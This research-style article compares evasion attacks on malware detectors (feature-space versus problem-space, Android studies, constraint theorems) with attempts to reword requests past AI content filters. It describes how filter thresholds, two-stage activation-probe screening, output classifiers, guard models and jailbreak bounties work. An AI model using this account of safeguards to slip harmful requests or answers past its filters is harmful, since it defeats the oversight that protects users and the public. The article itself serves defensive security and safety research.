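# Problem-space and feature-space attacks: can edits that keep the meaning defeat AI content filters?

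## Malware detectors and AI content filters as classifiers

A malware detector examines a file and decides whether to let it run. An AI content filter examines the messages between a person and a language model and blocks those that ask for or contain something dangerous, such as help with building a weapon. Both are classifiers, programs that sort objects into classes, here harmful and harmless. Both also face attackers who want them to misclassify objects and who can change an object before it reaches the classifier.

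Malware researchers distinguish two ways of making such changes. In a feature-space attack, the attacker alters the numbers that a detector computes from a file. This is convenient in a laboratory, but there may be no real file that would produce the altered numbers. In a problem-space attack, the attacker alters the file itself, which must still work as malware afterwards. This requirement rules out many changes that look promising in theory. It is much less clear whether anything similar constrains a person who rewords a request to get it past a content filter, since a request does not have to run as a program.

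### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier of this kind is a function f that takes an object x and returns a score f(x), usually between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the object looks more harmful. (Some filters reverse this scale, so 1 means safe.) The system blocks x if f(x) ≥ t, where t is a chosen threshold, and lets it through otherwise. A false positive is a harmless object that the system blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. Lowering t reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and raising it does the opposite, so reducing both requires a better f.

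In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) published data on more than 3.2 million files, representing each file as a list of 2,568 numbers. These included counts of byte values, fields from the file's header, matches against 76 text patterns and details of any digital signature. They trained a classifier that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees on files from 52 weeks, and tested it on files from the following 12. When the threshold was set so that 1% of harmless files were flagged, the classifier caught 94.48% of the malicious ones. The test set held 303,000 files of each kind, so there were about 3,000 false alarms and 16,700 missed pieces of malware. Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks need a false positive rate below 0.1%. A threshold high enough to achieve that would miss more malware.

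Content filters face a more lopsided version of the same problem, because nearly everything people send to a language model is harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described filters that Anthropic trained on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The filters raised the refusal rate on the company's real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presented a successor system that brought the rate down to 0.05%. The harder part is judging prompts that are not obviously harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) points out that a filter that relies on keywords will catch many unsafe prompts but will also block harmless questions that share vocabulary with dangerous ones.

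A filter's developer may accept many false alarms on purpose. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it told developers that the model's filters were deliberately conservative and would sometimes block benign technical work. In a July account of the model's cybersecurity filters, Anthropic used the term "safety margin" for the requests that are probably harmless but that the system blocks because they do not look clearly safe. The margin was wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

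By August, Anthropic had rewritten the rules for its biology filter and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update cut biology-related interventions by about 85%. A better scoring function f or a more lenient threshold t could each produce such a drop. Anthropic attributes it to finer discrimination and says it checked that the new filter still generally fires on harmful content, but it did not report miss rates from before and after the update.

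### Evasion

Evasion means deliberately causing false negatives. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classes it as an attack on a model already in use, in which the attacker changes only the input, whereas poisoning tampers with the training process. In the notation above, an evader starts from an object x with f(x) ≥ t and looks for a variant x′ with f(x′) < t that still does what x did. Without that last condition the task would be trivial, since an empty file or a polite greeting gets past any sensible filter.

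The meaning of "still does what x did" depends on the object. For images, researchers usually require that a person still recognize the picture. NIST lists further constraints for text and programs. An edited sentence must keep its original meaning, and an edited program or stream of network traffic must obey the rules of its application. NIST cites two studies of network-security classifiers, which found that attack methods from continuous domains such as images do not transfer easily because they produce inputs that could not occur in practice.

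Attacks that evade classifiers are older than chatbots. Researchers showed how to evade simple spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found ways to compute evasive inputs for more complex models, including neural networks. Those methods need full knowledge of the classifier, known as white-box access. Later attacks worked with black-box access, where the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the results.

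Attackers outside the laboratory often use simpler methods than the optimization common in the research literature. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords). Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 evasive examples among them. People had apparently made all 100 with simple edits to the images on the page, and there was no sign of optimization methods.

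A missed detection does not prove evasion, however. Joyce and colleagues also assembled 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products all failed to flag at first, but that at least five unrelated products flagged in a later scan. Their own classifiers struggled with these files too. Some of the files may have been carefully edited and others may simply have been new, but the selection method does not distinguish between the two.

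Rewording can also change a score when nobody is attacking the filter. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives the example of a filter that scores answers for safety, where 1 is safe and the threshold is 0.5. The filter gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98, but it gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", a score of 0.41 and so marked it unsafe. This error is a false alarm, but if innocent rewording can move a harmless sentence below the threshold, deliberate rewording might move a harmful one above it.

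### The two detectors side by side

| | Malware detector | AI content filter |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | A file, often as a list of measured properties | The text of a request, an answer or both; in some systems, the model's internal state |
| What it blocks | Programs and documents that would harm a computer or its owner | Requests for dangerous help, and answers that supply it |
| Who attacks it | People who write or spread malware | Users of the model |
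| What they want | Code running on someone else's machine | A useful answer that the safeguards would withhold |
| What an edit must keep | The behavior of the code | The power of the request to draw that answer |

The main difference, in the bottom row, is that a malicious file carries its own payload, the part that does what the attacker wants, and the victim's computer executes it exactly as written. A request accomplishes nothing by itself. Its payload includes the model's answer, so a disguised request succeeds only if the language model still interprets it correctly and answers it well. An input that gets a model to give an answer its safeguards should block is usually called a jailbreak. NIST classifies jailbreaks under a goal it calls misuse enablement, which it treats as especially relevant to generative AI.

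The correct verdict is also harder to establish for a request than for a file. Agreement among several antivirus products is a workable standard for files, but the same request may come from a researcher or from someone planning harm. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen they hope to prevent, and says that sophisticated actors exploit this ambiguity by making dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Such an attacker needs to disguise only the purpose of the request, not its technical content. Malware detection has a milder form of this problem because administrators and intruders use some of the same software, but the detector can at least examine what the program does.

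### Where filters sit around a language model

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak must first overcome this training. A filter is a separate component that developers can put in several places.

The simplest position for a classifier is in front of the model, where an input classifier reads the prompt before the model answers. An output classifier reads the answer instead. Sharma and colleagues used both. Each time the model generates a token (a word or piece of a word), their output classifier produces a new score that estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. When the score passes the threshold, the system stops the answer mid-sentence. Scoring during generation matters because users see the answer as the model writes it, and the system cannot take back what it has shown.

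Classifying the prompt and the answer separately can miss harmful exchanges, because an answer can look harmless without the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with its prompt. They also used the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. An activation probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds them up and converts the sum into a score. Since the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation.

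The final version of their system screens all traffic with the probe and sends only suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can tolerate many false positives because a flag there leads to further checking, not a refusal. The probe therefore runs with a low threshold t, and the second stage decides the doubtful cases. In an earlier two-stage version without the probe, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

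Many filters outside the large AI companies' own products are guard models, which are separate language models that label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern in 2023 by checking a text against a list of risk categories. Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian work similarly, and *CourtGuard* (2026) tested the more recent gpt-oss-safeguard, which has 20 billion parameters. Guard models differ in what they label. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), WildGuard judges whether the user's intent is malicious, whether the answer is risky, and whether the model refused. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, covers PolyGuard and Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, which both judge prompts and answers, and a guard that can also judge the written reasoning. Guard models also vary widely in size. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes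 one with 0.3 billion parameters and compares it with others of 7 to 27 billion.

Guard models generally work from text alone. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) evaluated four, including Llama Guard 3, and none had access to the activations of the model it was guarding. An operator can therefore attach a guard to a model whose internals are inaccessible. However, the guard has to interpret a disguised request by itself, and may do so less accurately than the much larger model it guards.

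The big developers combine several of these components. When a classifier fires on Fable 5, the conversation continues, but the request passes to a less capable model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch and Opus 5 by August. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version describes one underlying model released both as Claude Fable 5.1, for general use with extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and as Claude Mythos 5.1, with a different level of safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar layering of trained refusals, system-level classifiers and detection after the fact, with classifiers on activations since GPT-5.6, and warns that the checks may slow or stop legitimate work. The model also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

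### What counts as a successful attack

Developers red-team such systems by inviting people to attack them and report what works. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 participants, offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, and estimate that the participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Participants were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on the vast majority of questions in a domain. They had to get answers to ten dangerous questions. Graders compared each answer with an unrestricted model's answer to the same question, and one criterion was that it have at least half as much detail.

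This standard rests on reasoning similar to that of malware researchers, who require that edited malware still run because a program that crashes on launch is of little use to its author. Sharma and colleagues worry most about non-experts, who cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one and need help with many steps in a row. A jailbreak that yields vague or unreliable answers is of little use to them.

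It is unclear how closely AI content filters resemble malware detectors. A computer executes code literally, so one misplaced byte can break a program, whereas a language model can handle misspellings, odd phrasing and unfinished sentences, which gives an attacker far more room to edit. But the attacker needs the model to answer, and to answer correctly, and a filter that checks answers can examine exactly what the attacker wants. Malware must still run after it is edited. Edited requests may or may not face a similar limit, and if they do, it could lie in the wording of the request or in the quality of the answer.

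## Feature space and problem space

Researchers had been attacking malware detectors in both feature space and problem space for years when a 2020 conference paper on Android malware gave the two kinds of attack a common set of definitions. Earlier work had mentioned most of the requirements for a real attack, but never all together. *Machine Learning for Security in Hostile Environments* (Pendlebury, 2021), a doctoral thesis by one of the paper's lead authors, explains the definitions at length. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025) is an extended journal version of the conference paper.

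### The feature-space attack

A detector usually scores an object, such as a file, in two steps. A feature mapping φ turns the object z into a list of numbers x = φ(z), called its feature vector, and a scoring function h turns x into the score. The problem space Z contains every object the detector might receive, such as all Android apps. The feature space X contains the feature vectors and has one dimension per feature.

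Some feature vectors are very long. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes an Android detector, built for a competition, in which φ could produce up to 1,461,078 entries, each 1 if the app has a certain property and 0 if not. A neural network can compute its own features from the raw input instead of using properties that someone chose, and the definition of φ covers these features too.

If there are several classes, h_i(x) measures how well x fits class i, and the classifier picks the class with the highest value. An attacker who wants it to pick class c tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

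J(x) = (the highest h_i(x) among the classes other than c) − h_c(x)

When J(x) is negative, c has the highest value and the attack has worked. A cautious attacker can require J(x) < −κ, where κ is a chosen margin of confidence. Malware detection is simpler because there are only two classes and usually one score, so J is that score minus the threshold. The detector flags the object if J is positive and lets it through if J is negative.

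A feature-space attack starts from x and looks for a perturbation δ, a list of numbers that the attacker adds to x:

find the δ that makes J(x + δ) smallest, where δ satisfies Ω

The attack succeeds if J(x + δ*) < 0, where δ* is the best perturbation. When h is differentiable, the attacker can search for δ* quickly using the gradient of J. The gradient points in the direction of J's steepest increase, so the attacker takes a small step in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

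Ω is the set of feature-space constraints, which limit how the feature values may change. For an image, Ω might keep every pixel between 0 and 255 and cap the total size of the change so that the picture still looks like the original. For an app, Ω might let features change from 0 to 1 but not from 1 to 0, because adding a call to the operating system is usually safe, while removing one may break the app.

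If Ω is too loose, the search can end at a vector that no real object has. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from phishing detection. One feature records whether a page's code uses the function that opens an email. It can only be 0 or 1, but an attack that treats it as an ordinary number may set it to 0.5. The other example is a page on which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites, percentages that are possible separately but not together.

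Rules against the first kind of error follow from the design of the features. Rules about how features relate to each other are harder to write by hand, so Ben-Tov and colleagues extracted them from data, using database methods for finding combinations of values that rarely or never occur. They judge a set of rules by whether it rejects vectors from outside the real domain (soundness) and accepts vectors from inside it (completeness). Their system finds an evasive vector and then adjusts it to satisfy the extracted rules. In a test with phishing pages, they had more success turning these vectors into real pages than with vectors from earlier methods.

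Rules learned from data are only an estimate of what is possible, because a combination missing from a data set may just be rare. The protection such rules give is also easy to overestimate. An earlier study, whose attacks succeeded at most 60% of the time, concluded that the rules make classifiers harder to attack. Ben-Tov and colleagues used the same type of rule with a better search, and their attacks succeeded 87.6% of the time.

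### Why the feature mapping does not run backwards

An attacker who has found an evasive vector x + δ* still needs an object with those features. The attacker usually can't run φ in reverse to get one, a difficulty that security researchers call the inverse feature-mapping problem.

One reason is that φ is usually not surjective, so some vectors in the feature space belong to no object, as with the phishing page with the impossible links. φ is usually not injective either, so different objects can share a vector. For example, a detector that records only which calls an app contains will give the same vector to two apps that make the same calls in a different order. So even when a suitable object exists, the vector does not determine it, and another object with the same vector may behave quite differently.

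The feature mapping is not injective, meaning different apps can have the same features, and this is a problem for the defender too. If a harmful app and a harmless one have the same features, any classifier h gives them the same score, so the detector must be wrong about one of them. Adding features can separate the two, but Pendlebury notes that too many features also give an attacker more directions to move in.

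The mapping φ may also not be differentiable. For example, an app either requests a permission or does not, with nothing in between, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. Where φ is differentiable, the attacker can carry the gradient back through it to the object. The gradient shows which parts of the object to change and in which direction, even though φ has no true inverse.

Attackers usually look for a real edit whose features come close to the ideal ones. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) points out that the best real edit may not have features close to the ideal ones. Feature-space and problem-space attacks can therefore give different estimates of how robust the same detector is. The benchmark that *DeepTrust* used has a separate track for attacks that modify the apps themselves rather than their feature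 vectors.

How serious the problem is depends on the kind of object:

| | Digital images | Programs | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object | A grid of pixel values | Code and its accompanying files | A sequence of words or tokens |
| Typical features | Numbers that a network computes from the pixels | Permissions, calls, strings and other components | Numbers that a network computes from the words |
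| How far back the gradient reaches | To each pixel | Usually not beyond the feature vector | To the vector for each word, but not to the choice of word |
| What the attacker does with an ideal vector | Rounds each pixel to a whole number | Searches for a working program with similar features | Searches for words with similar vectors |

Digital images are the easy case because the attacker can set every pixel independently. Physical objects are harder. For example, an attacker who wants to fool a face-recognition camera with patterned eyeglass frames needs colors that a printer can reproduce and a pattern that still works when the head turns.

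Text lies between images and programs in how easily an attacker can turn a feature-space change into a real input. A neural network turns each word into a vector, and every later step is differentiable, so the attacker can use the gradient to find which words affect the score most. But a slightly shifted vector usually doesn't correspond to any word, so the attacker has to choose from the words that exist.

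*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) bears on the inverse problem for text. It proves that transformer language models, the type behind current chatbots, give different texts different internal representations. It also reports billions of tests on six models, which found no two texts that shared a representation, and presents an algorithm that recovers the exact text from a model's activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the representation of a text of T tokens as a matrix of T vectors, one for each position, produced by the model's last layer. Under conditions that the older model GPT-2 meets, each matrix the model produces comes from exactly one text, but computing that text efficiently is hard.

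This makes φ injective but not surjective. The algorithm starts from activations that some text has produced, whereas an attacker who adjusts activations to get a better score may reach activations that no text produces. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows a finite number of ten-token texts, about 10^47, while the possible matrices form a continuum, so nearly all of them correspond to no text. The theorem also does not cover filters that use simpler features. For example, a filter that only counts words gives the same vector to "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

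### The problem-space attack

A problem-space attack consists of transformations. A transformation takes a real object and returns another one. It may add something, remove something or do both. Let T stand for a sequence of transformations that the attacker applies one after another, so that T(z) is the edited object. The attack is then the following problem:

find the T that makes J(φ(T(z))) smallest, where T(z) satisfies Γ

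Γ, the set of problem-space constraints, has four parts. The most basic is the set of available transformations, which are the edits the attacker can make. An attacker without a program's source code may be able to add code but not safely remove any. For a digital image, the available edits are those that keep each pixel value a whole number from 0 to 255.

The requirement that the object still do its job is known as preserved semantics. For software, one would like to demand that z and T(z) behave identically. However, no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they do, so the definition relies on a chosen set of tests, Υ. For each test τ in Υ, the edited object must give the same result as the original:

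⟦z⟧τ = ⟦T(z)⟧τ

A test might run both programs on the same input and compare the output. This makes the requirement checkable, but what counts as meeting it depends on the tests. If the tests are weak, a program whose harmful function no longer works will pass them, and the attack that broke the malware will count as a success.

Plausibility means that the edited object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. This is hard to check automatically, and researchers have often relied on human judges. In a study of attacks that disguise who wrote source code, for example, developers judged whether the altered code looked human-written. Formally, each check π in a set Π must return 1 for the edited object T(z).

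Finally, the edit must be robust to preprocessing, meaning it survives whatever cleaning the system does before classification. A system may compress images, filter noise out of recordings or delete program code that never runs. The definition requires A(T(z)) = T(z) for every expected cleaning step A, so cleaning must leave the edited object unchanged. This is stricter than an attacker needs, since an object that changes a little in cleaning might still work and still evade the classifier. But it excludes attacks that depend on incidental features, which a defender can remove as easily as an attacker can exploit them. For example, one attack on PDF malware detectors revealed that a classifier gave great weight to the presence of font objects, which have nothing to do with harm.

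The list has changed slightly since 2020. Cortellazzi and colleagues replace robustness to preprocessing with absent artifacts. An artifact is a trace that the editing leaves behind, such as a permission that the app requests but never uses. A simple rule may detect it without machine learning. *REPLICANT* (2026), which covers attacks on malware detectors and defenses against those attacks, keeps the older list.

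Γ and Ω describe the same limits at different levels. If real edits can only add calls to an app, the corresponding features can only increase, so in this sense Γ determines Ω. But Γ also includes requirements that may not show up clearly in the feature vector, such as that the app still work. Every change that Γ permits should satisfy Ω, but many changes that satisfy Ω don't correspond to any valid edit.

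### Side-effect features

Suppose an attacker wants to add a single feature to a program, a call to an operating system function. The call needs valid arguments, and the program may have to import other code before it can make the call. Each of these additions can create more features, known as side-effect features. The vector η represents the resulting changes. The attacker aimed for x + δ*, but the edited object has the features x + δ* + η.

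*DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) shows how a small edit can bring extra code with it. In its example, an attacker wants to add one web address to an Android app, using an earlier technique that copies code from harmless apps. The technique copies the entire class (a unit of program code) containing the address. That class refers to a second class, which manages telephone functions, so the technique must also add a stand-in for the second class. The copied code also includes a call that the attack doesn't need.

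Pendlebury compares side effects to projection in numerical optimization. When a search leaves the permitted region, the algorithm moves it back, normally to the nearest permitted point. Here the permitted region is the set of vectors of valid edited objects, and it may have several separate pieces. The vector η is the move from the ideal point back into the region.

The comparison is imperfect because nobody has a formula for the set of working apps, whereas an optimizer normally has one for the permitted region and can calculate where to put the point. The attacker generally has to make the edit and compute the new features to learn the exact side effects. The same added code can have different side effects in two programs, for instance because one already contains a component that the code needs.

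Attackers therefore have to search. Pendlebury distinguishes problem-driven searches, which begin with random changes to the object and learn from the results, from gradient-driven searches, which use an approximate inverse of φ to choose promising edits. According to *REPLICANT*, problem-space attacks avoid the inverse problem by starting from edits whose effects on the features are known. Scano and colleagues encode the edits to account for their side effects, so that gradient descent can optimize the whole attack. None of these methods produces an exact inverse of φ, and the attacker can reach only the feature vectors that the available edits can produce.

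### An example with four features

The effect of each constraint is easiest to see with a small invented detector. It reads four yes-or-no features, A, B, C and D, and computes

J = 3A + 2B − 2.5C + 1.5D − 1

As before, the detector flags an object when its score J is positive. A piece of malware has A and B but not C or D, so its vector is (1, 1, 0, 0). Its score is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so the detector flags it.

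An attacker who could set every feature freely would do best to remove A and B, which raise the score, and add C, which lowers it. The resulting vector, (0, 0, 1, 0), scores −2.5 − 1 = −3.5 and passes easily.

Now suppose the payload needs A, just as malware that sends text messages needs permission to send them. A is then a conserved feature, meaning the attacker cannot change it on its own without breaking the payload. Ω must keep A at 1, and the best vector in feature space becomes (1, 0, 1, 0). Its score is 3 − 2.5 − 1 = −0.5, so it still narrowly passes.

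Suppose also that C cannot occur without D, perhaps because the code that produces C has to import a component that the detector counts as D. The attacker planned the change δ* = (0, −1, 1, 0), but any real edit that makes this change has the side effect η = (0, 0, 0, 1). The real object has the vector (1, 0, 1, 1) and scores 3 − 2.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 1, so the detector catches it.

No other edit does better. With A fixed and C tied to D, only six vectors remain:

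| Vector (A, B, C, D) | Score |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 3 |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | 3.5 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0), the original | 4 |
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | 5.5 |

All six scores are positive, so this piece of malware cannot evade this detector, although an attack on the feature vector alone appeared to succeed. *Phantomware* (2026), in discussing how to generate training data for detectors, makes the general point that for some combinations of malware and detector, no working variant evades detection, so no algorithm can find one. This impossibility holds only for a particular combination of malware, detector and available edits. If the attacker finds another way to obtain C without D, a score of −0.5 becomes possible again.

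One can check every case with four features but not with a million, so when a real attack fails, it is usually unclear whether no evasive variant exists or the search missed one.

Side effects can also help the attacker, because η can lower the score as well as raise it. Suppose D had a weight of −1.5 instead of 1.5, and the attacker stopped searching at (1, 0, 1, 0), the first vector with a negative score. The attacker would expect a score of −0.5, but adding C would also add D, and the real object would score −2. A side effect can help in this way only if the attacker stopped before finding the lowest score that Ω allows, since no permitted vector scores lower than that.

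### Two theorems

The formalism includes two theorems about when a problem-space attack exists. The first gives a necessary condition:

A problem-space attack on z exists only if a feature-space attack on x = φ(z) exists under Ω.

To see why, suppose that a valid sequence of edits T succeeds, and let δ be the change in the features, φ(T(z)) − x. The edits satisfy Γ, and every feature change that Γ permits also satisfies Ω, so δ satisfies Ω. The score J(x + δ) is the score of the edited object, which is negative because the attack succeeded. So δ is a successful feature-space attack.

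This offers a quick check before anyone edits a real object. If the attacker in the example could add features but not remove them, the best feature vector would be (1, 1, 1, 0), with a score of 1.5. There would be no feature-space attack, so there would be no reason to look for a real one. The theorem is also useful to defenders. If they could prove that no δ within Ω gets past the detector, no real edit would get past it either.

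However, the proof assumes that Ω excludes nothing real, or is "complete" in Ben-Tov and colleagues' terms. If a defender learns the rules from a data set that lacks some unusual but possible kind of app, the feature-space search will never consider such apps, but an attacker can still build one. A cap on the size of the change can cause the same error. Caps make sense for images, where a large change would be visible, but a program can gain many features and still work. Pendlebury therefore considers them less relevant to problem-space attacks.

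The second theorem gives a sufficient condition:

A problem-space attack on a piece of content z exists if two conditions hold. First, a feature-space attack on its feature vector x = φ(z) exists under the constraints Ω. Second, for every feature change δ that satisfies Ω, some valid sequence of edits T produces that change, so that φ(T(z)) = x + δ.

The second condition holds for every permitted δ, so it holds for the successful one, δ*. Some valid edited object therefore has exactly the features x + δ*, with no side effects, and its score is negative. Pendlebury's proof constructs the edits one feature at a time. An attacker who can change any single feature by any amount without changing the rest can apply the entries of δ* in turn. Digital images come close to this ideal, because the attacker can change any pixel without changing its neighbors.

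In the example, the second condition fails because no edit adds C without D. Adding the missing rule to Ω, along with the rule that keeps A, fixes this. But Ω then excludes (1, 0, 1, 0), and the best permitted vector becomes (1, 0, 1, 1), which scores 1, so the first condition fails instead and the conclusion does not change. The more exactly Ω describes which vectors valid objects can have, the smaller the difference between the two attacks. With a perfect Ω, one would exist whenever the other did, but nobody knows how to write a perfect Ω for software.

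The sufficient condition is also much stronger than an attacker needs, since one evasive vector that corresponds to a working object is enough. If the condition holds for only some of the features, the attacker can search just those. In the example, the attacker can remove B and add D independently of everything else, but these two changes alone cannot bring the score below 2.

A language model's activations fall far short of the condition. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* explains that the vector at each position depends on every token up to that point. Changing one word near the start of a text can therefore alter the vectors at all later positions, and an attacker who tries to change one number will usually change many others.

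In most practical cases, a feature-space attack exists, but the attacker can make only some of the necessary changes, or can make them only with side effects. The two theorems do not settle whether a real attack exists in such cases. Finding out requires building the edited object and testing whether it still works, as the 2020 paper did with Android malware.

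## What it means for edited malware still to work

Testing whether an edited program still works is hard because no general method can establish that two programs behave alike. To prove this, we can take any program P and build a second program, Q, that runs P with its output switched off and then prints "done". A third program, R, runs forever and prints nothing. Q and R behave identically unless P finishes, in which case Q prints "done". An algorithm that could compare any two programs could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

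This rules out a method that works for all programs, but we may still be able to prove that a particular edit doesn't change what a program does. For example, bytes added after the end of a Windows program don't affect its behavior because the computer never executes them. Researchers say such an edit preserves semantics by construction.

For more complicated edits, researchers rely on tests. Malware often produces no visible output to compare, so they run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what a program does, and check that the malicious behavior is still there. In one attack on PDF detectors, the researchers checked that the edited files still made their malicious network connections.

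This kind of test covers only the observed run. Malware may wait for a certain date or a command from its operator, and if neither comes during the test, researchers compare only the harmless part of the program. Some malware also checks for a sandbox and stays inactive if it detects one. Both the original and the edited version then do nothing, so the edited version passes even if it is broken. Scano and colleagues used a physical phone partly for this reason. They add that malicious code on Android often runs in the background without changing the screen or writing to the logs, and that the random tapping many studies use to exercise an app reaches only part of its code.

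### Adding without removing

Many published attacks only add to a program, because added code that never runs should leave the harmful part unchanged. For example, the attack in the 2020 Android paper copied pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones. Moving malicious code into a harmless app instead would have required a data set with the malicious lines marked.

Even additions can change what an app does. An Android app can declare that it opens PDF files, and the phone then offers the app whenever the user opens a PDF. If an attacker copied such a declaration from a harmless app, the user might start the copied code by accident. The 2020 paper excluded these declarations from its edits.

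A larger problem for the attacker is that a defender can remove any part of a program that doesn't affect its behavior. Adding unused bytes to the end of a Windows file preserves its behavior, but a detector can undo the attack by discarding redundant bytes before scoring the file. Program-analysis tools can also look for code that never runs and delete it. The attacker therefore needs to add code that never runs but that these tools can't prove is unreachable. Undecidability helps the attacker here, because no algorithm can recognize all dead code, just as none can check every edited program.

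All of this assumes static analysis, in which the detector examines a program without running it. A detector that monitors the program's behavior would record nothing from code that never runs.

### Where earlier attacks fell short

The 2020 paper used its constraints Γ to criticize earlier attacks on programs. The main problem with an Android attack that Yang and colleagues published in 2017 was that it didn't reliably preserve semantics. They never defined which behavior their edits had to preserve, and the edits broke most of the apps, on average after ten or more changes. Evading a more resistant detector could take over fifty changes.

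Grosse and colleagues, also in 2017, reduced the risk of breaking an Android app by changing only single lines in its manifest, the file that lists the app's components and permissions. But a defender can easily find and delete a permission that no code uses or an entry for a component that does not exist, so these edits are not robust to preprocessing.

In 2018, Rosenberg and colleagues attacked Windows malware detectors by adding operating system calls that run but accomplish nothing. The attack preserved the program's semantics well because it kept the original sequence of calls and their results. But according to the 2020 paper, a defender could filter out calls with no effect, and the way the attack connected the new calls to the program is a known sign of malware.

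The available transformations can also be too weak to evade detection. Quiring and colleagues showed in 2019 that small changes of style, such as replacing one kind of loop with another, can disguise who wrote a program. These changes preserve behavior well, but they would not fool a malware detector whose features reflect what the program does.

### The Android study of 2020

The paper then tested its own attack on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malware. The target was DREBIN, a detector from 2014 that records which permissions, web addresses and other components an app contains, gives each a weight and adds up the weights. The attacker knew everything about the detector, including its training data and weights.

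The study also tested attacks on Sec-SVM, a version of DREBIN meant to be harder to evade. Sec-SVM caps the size of every weight at k, so adding or removing one feature can lower the score by at most k, and an attacker starting from a score of J needs more than J/k changes. For example, if the score is 4 and the cap is 0.25, the attacker needs at least 17 changes. Without the cap, adding a single feature with a weight of −5 would be enough.

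Sec-SVM's resistance came with weaker detection of unmodified malware. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, DREBIN missed 622 before any attack, and Sec-SVM missed 1,844. The paper attributes the loss partly to Sec-SVM's design and partly to the training procedure used in the study.

The attack evaded both detectors with every app the researchers managed to edit, whether they aimed for a score just below the detection threshold or one well inside the range of harmless apps. These 100% success rates exclude apps on which the editing software crashed. The software completed 89.5% of the edits in the easiest setting (DREBIN, just below the threshold) and 73.3% in the hardest (Sec-SVM, well below it). The paper treats the crashes as bugs in a research tool, which is reasonable when the question is whether evasion is possible at all. An attacker using that tool would still have failed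 on about 10% to 27% of the apps, depending on the setting.

Most edits took less than 100 seconds, and none took more than about 33 minutes. Evading Sec-SVM required changing more features than evading DREBIN, but the edited apps looked hardly any more unusual, and most stayed within the normal range for harmless apps on the paper's summary statistics. Copying one piece of code adds many features, so the number of changed features is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. The paper concluded that Sec-SVM's original evaluation, which counted features, had overestimated its robustness.

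In the 2025 extended version, Cortellazzi and colleagues report tests on 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018. They again found that they could evade both a leading detector and its hardened version, and they generated thousands of evasive apps, taking a few minutes on average for each.

### The same attack under stricter tests

The 2020 paper argued that its edits preserved behavior by construction, because the added code never ran. As a further check, each edited app was installed and started on a simulated phone, though the paper acknowledged that this test could not cover every path through the program.

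Scano and colleagues repeated the attack using its original code. To compare an edited app with its unedited version, they ran both for four minutes and recorded calls to security-relevant functions. The edited app passed only if it called every function on the unedited version's record. The table gives their results for the 2020 attack, a 2023 attack called AdvDroidZero and their own method. They installed more apps than they ran because running them takes longer.

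| Attack | Installed | Ran without fatal errors | Called the same functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 attack, original code | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 2020 attack, first repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| 2020 attack, second repair | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Scano and colleagues | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The original code produced only four apps from 100 attempts against DREBIN, and none against Sec-SVM, because two pieces of software were incompatible. Some of these failures may have occurred because the research software was out of date. After the first repair, every app evaded detection and installed, but Android rejected some of the added code at startup. A test of installation alone would have counted all 100 apps as successes.

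The second repair got the apps running, but many still behaved differently from the originals. (The paper's table gives 32 matching apps out of 50, while its text gives 38.) Scano and colleagues trace the changed behavior to the conditions that keep the added code from running. The conditions themselves ran, and they affected which of the original calls took place. The argument from construction did not account for this effect, and only a stricter test revealed it.

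The stricter test checks only which functions ran, so an app that called the right function with the wrong data might pass. An app can also fail the test for reasons unrelated to the edit. Of the four apps that failed with Scano and colleagues' own method, two stopped working even when the researchers unpacked and rebuilt them without changes, and in the other two the recording tool missed some of the calls.

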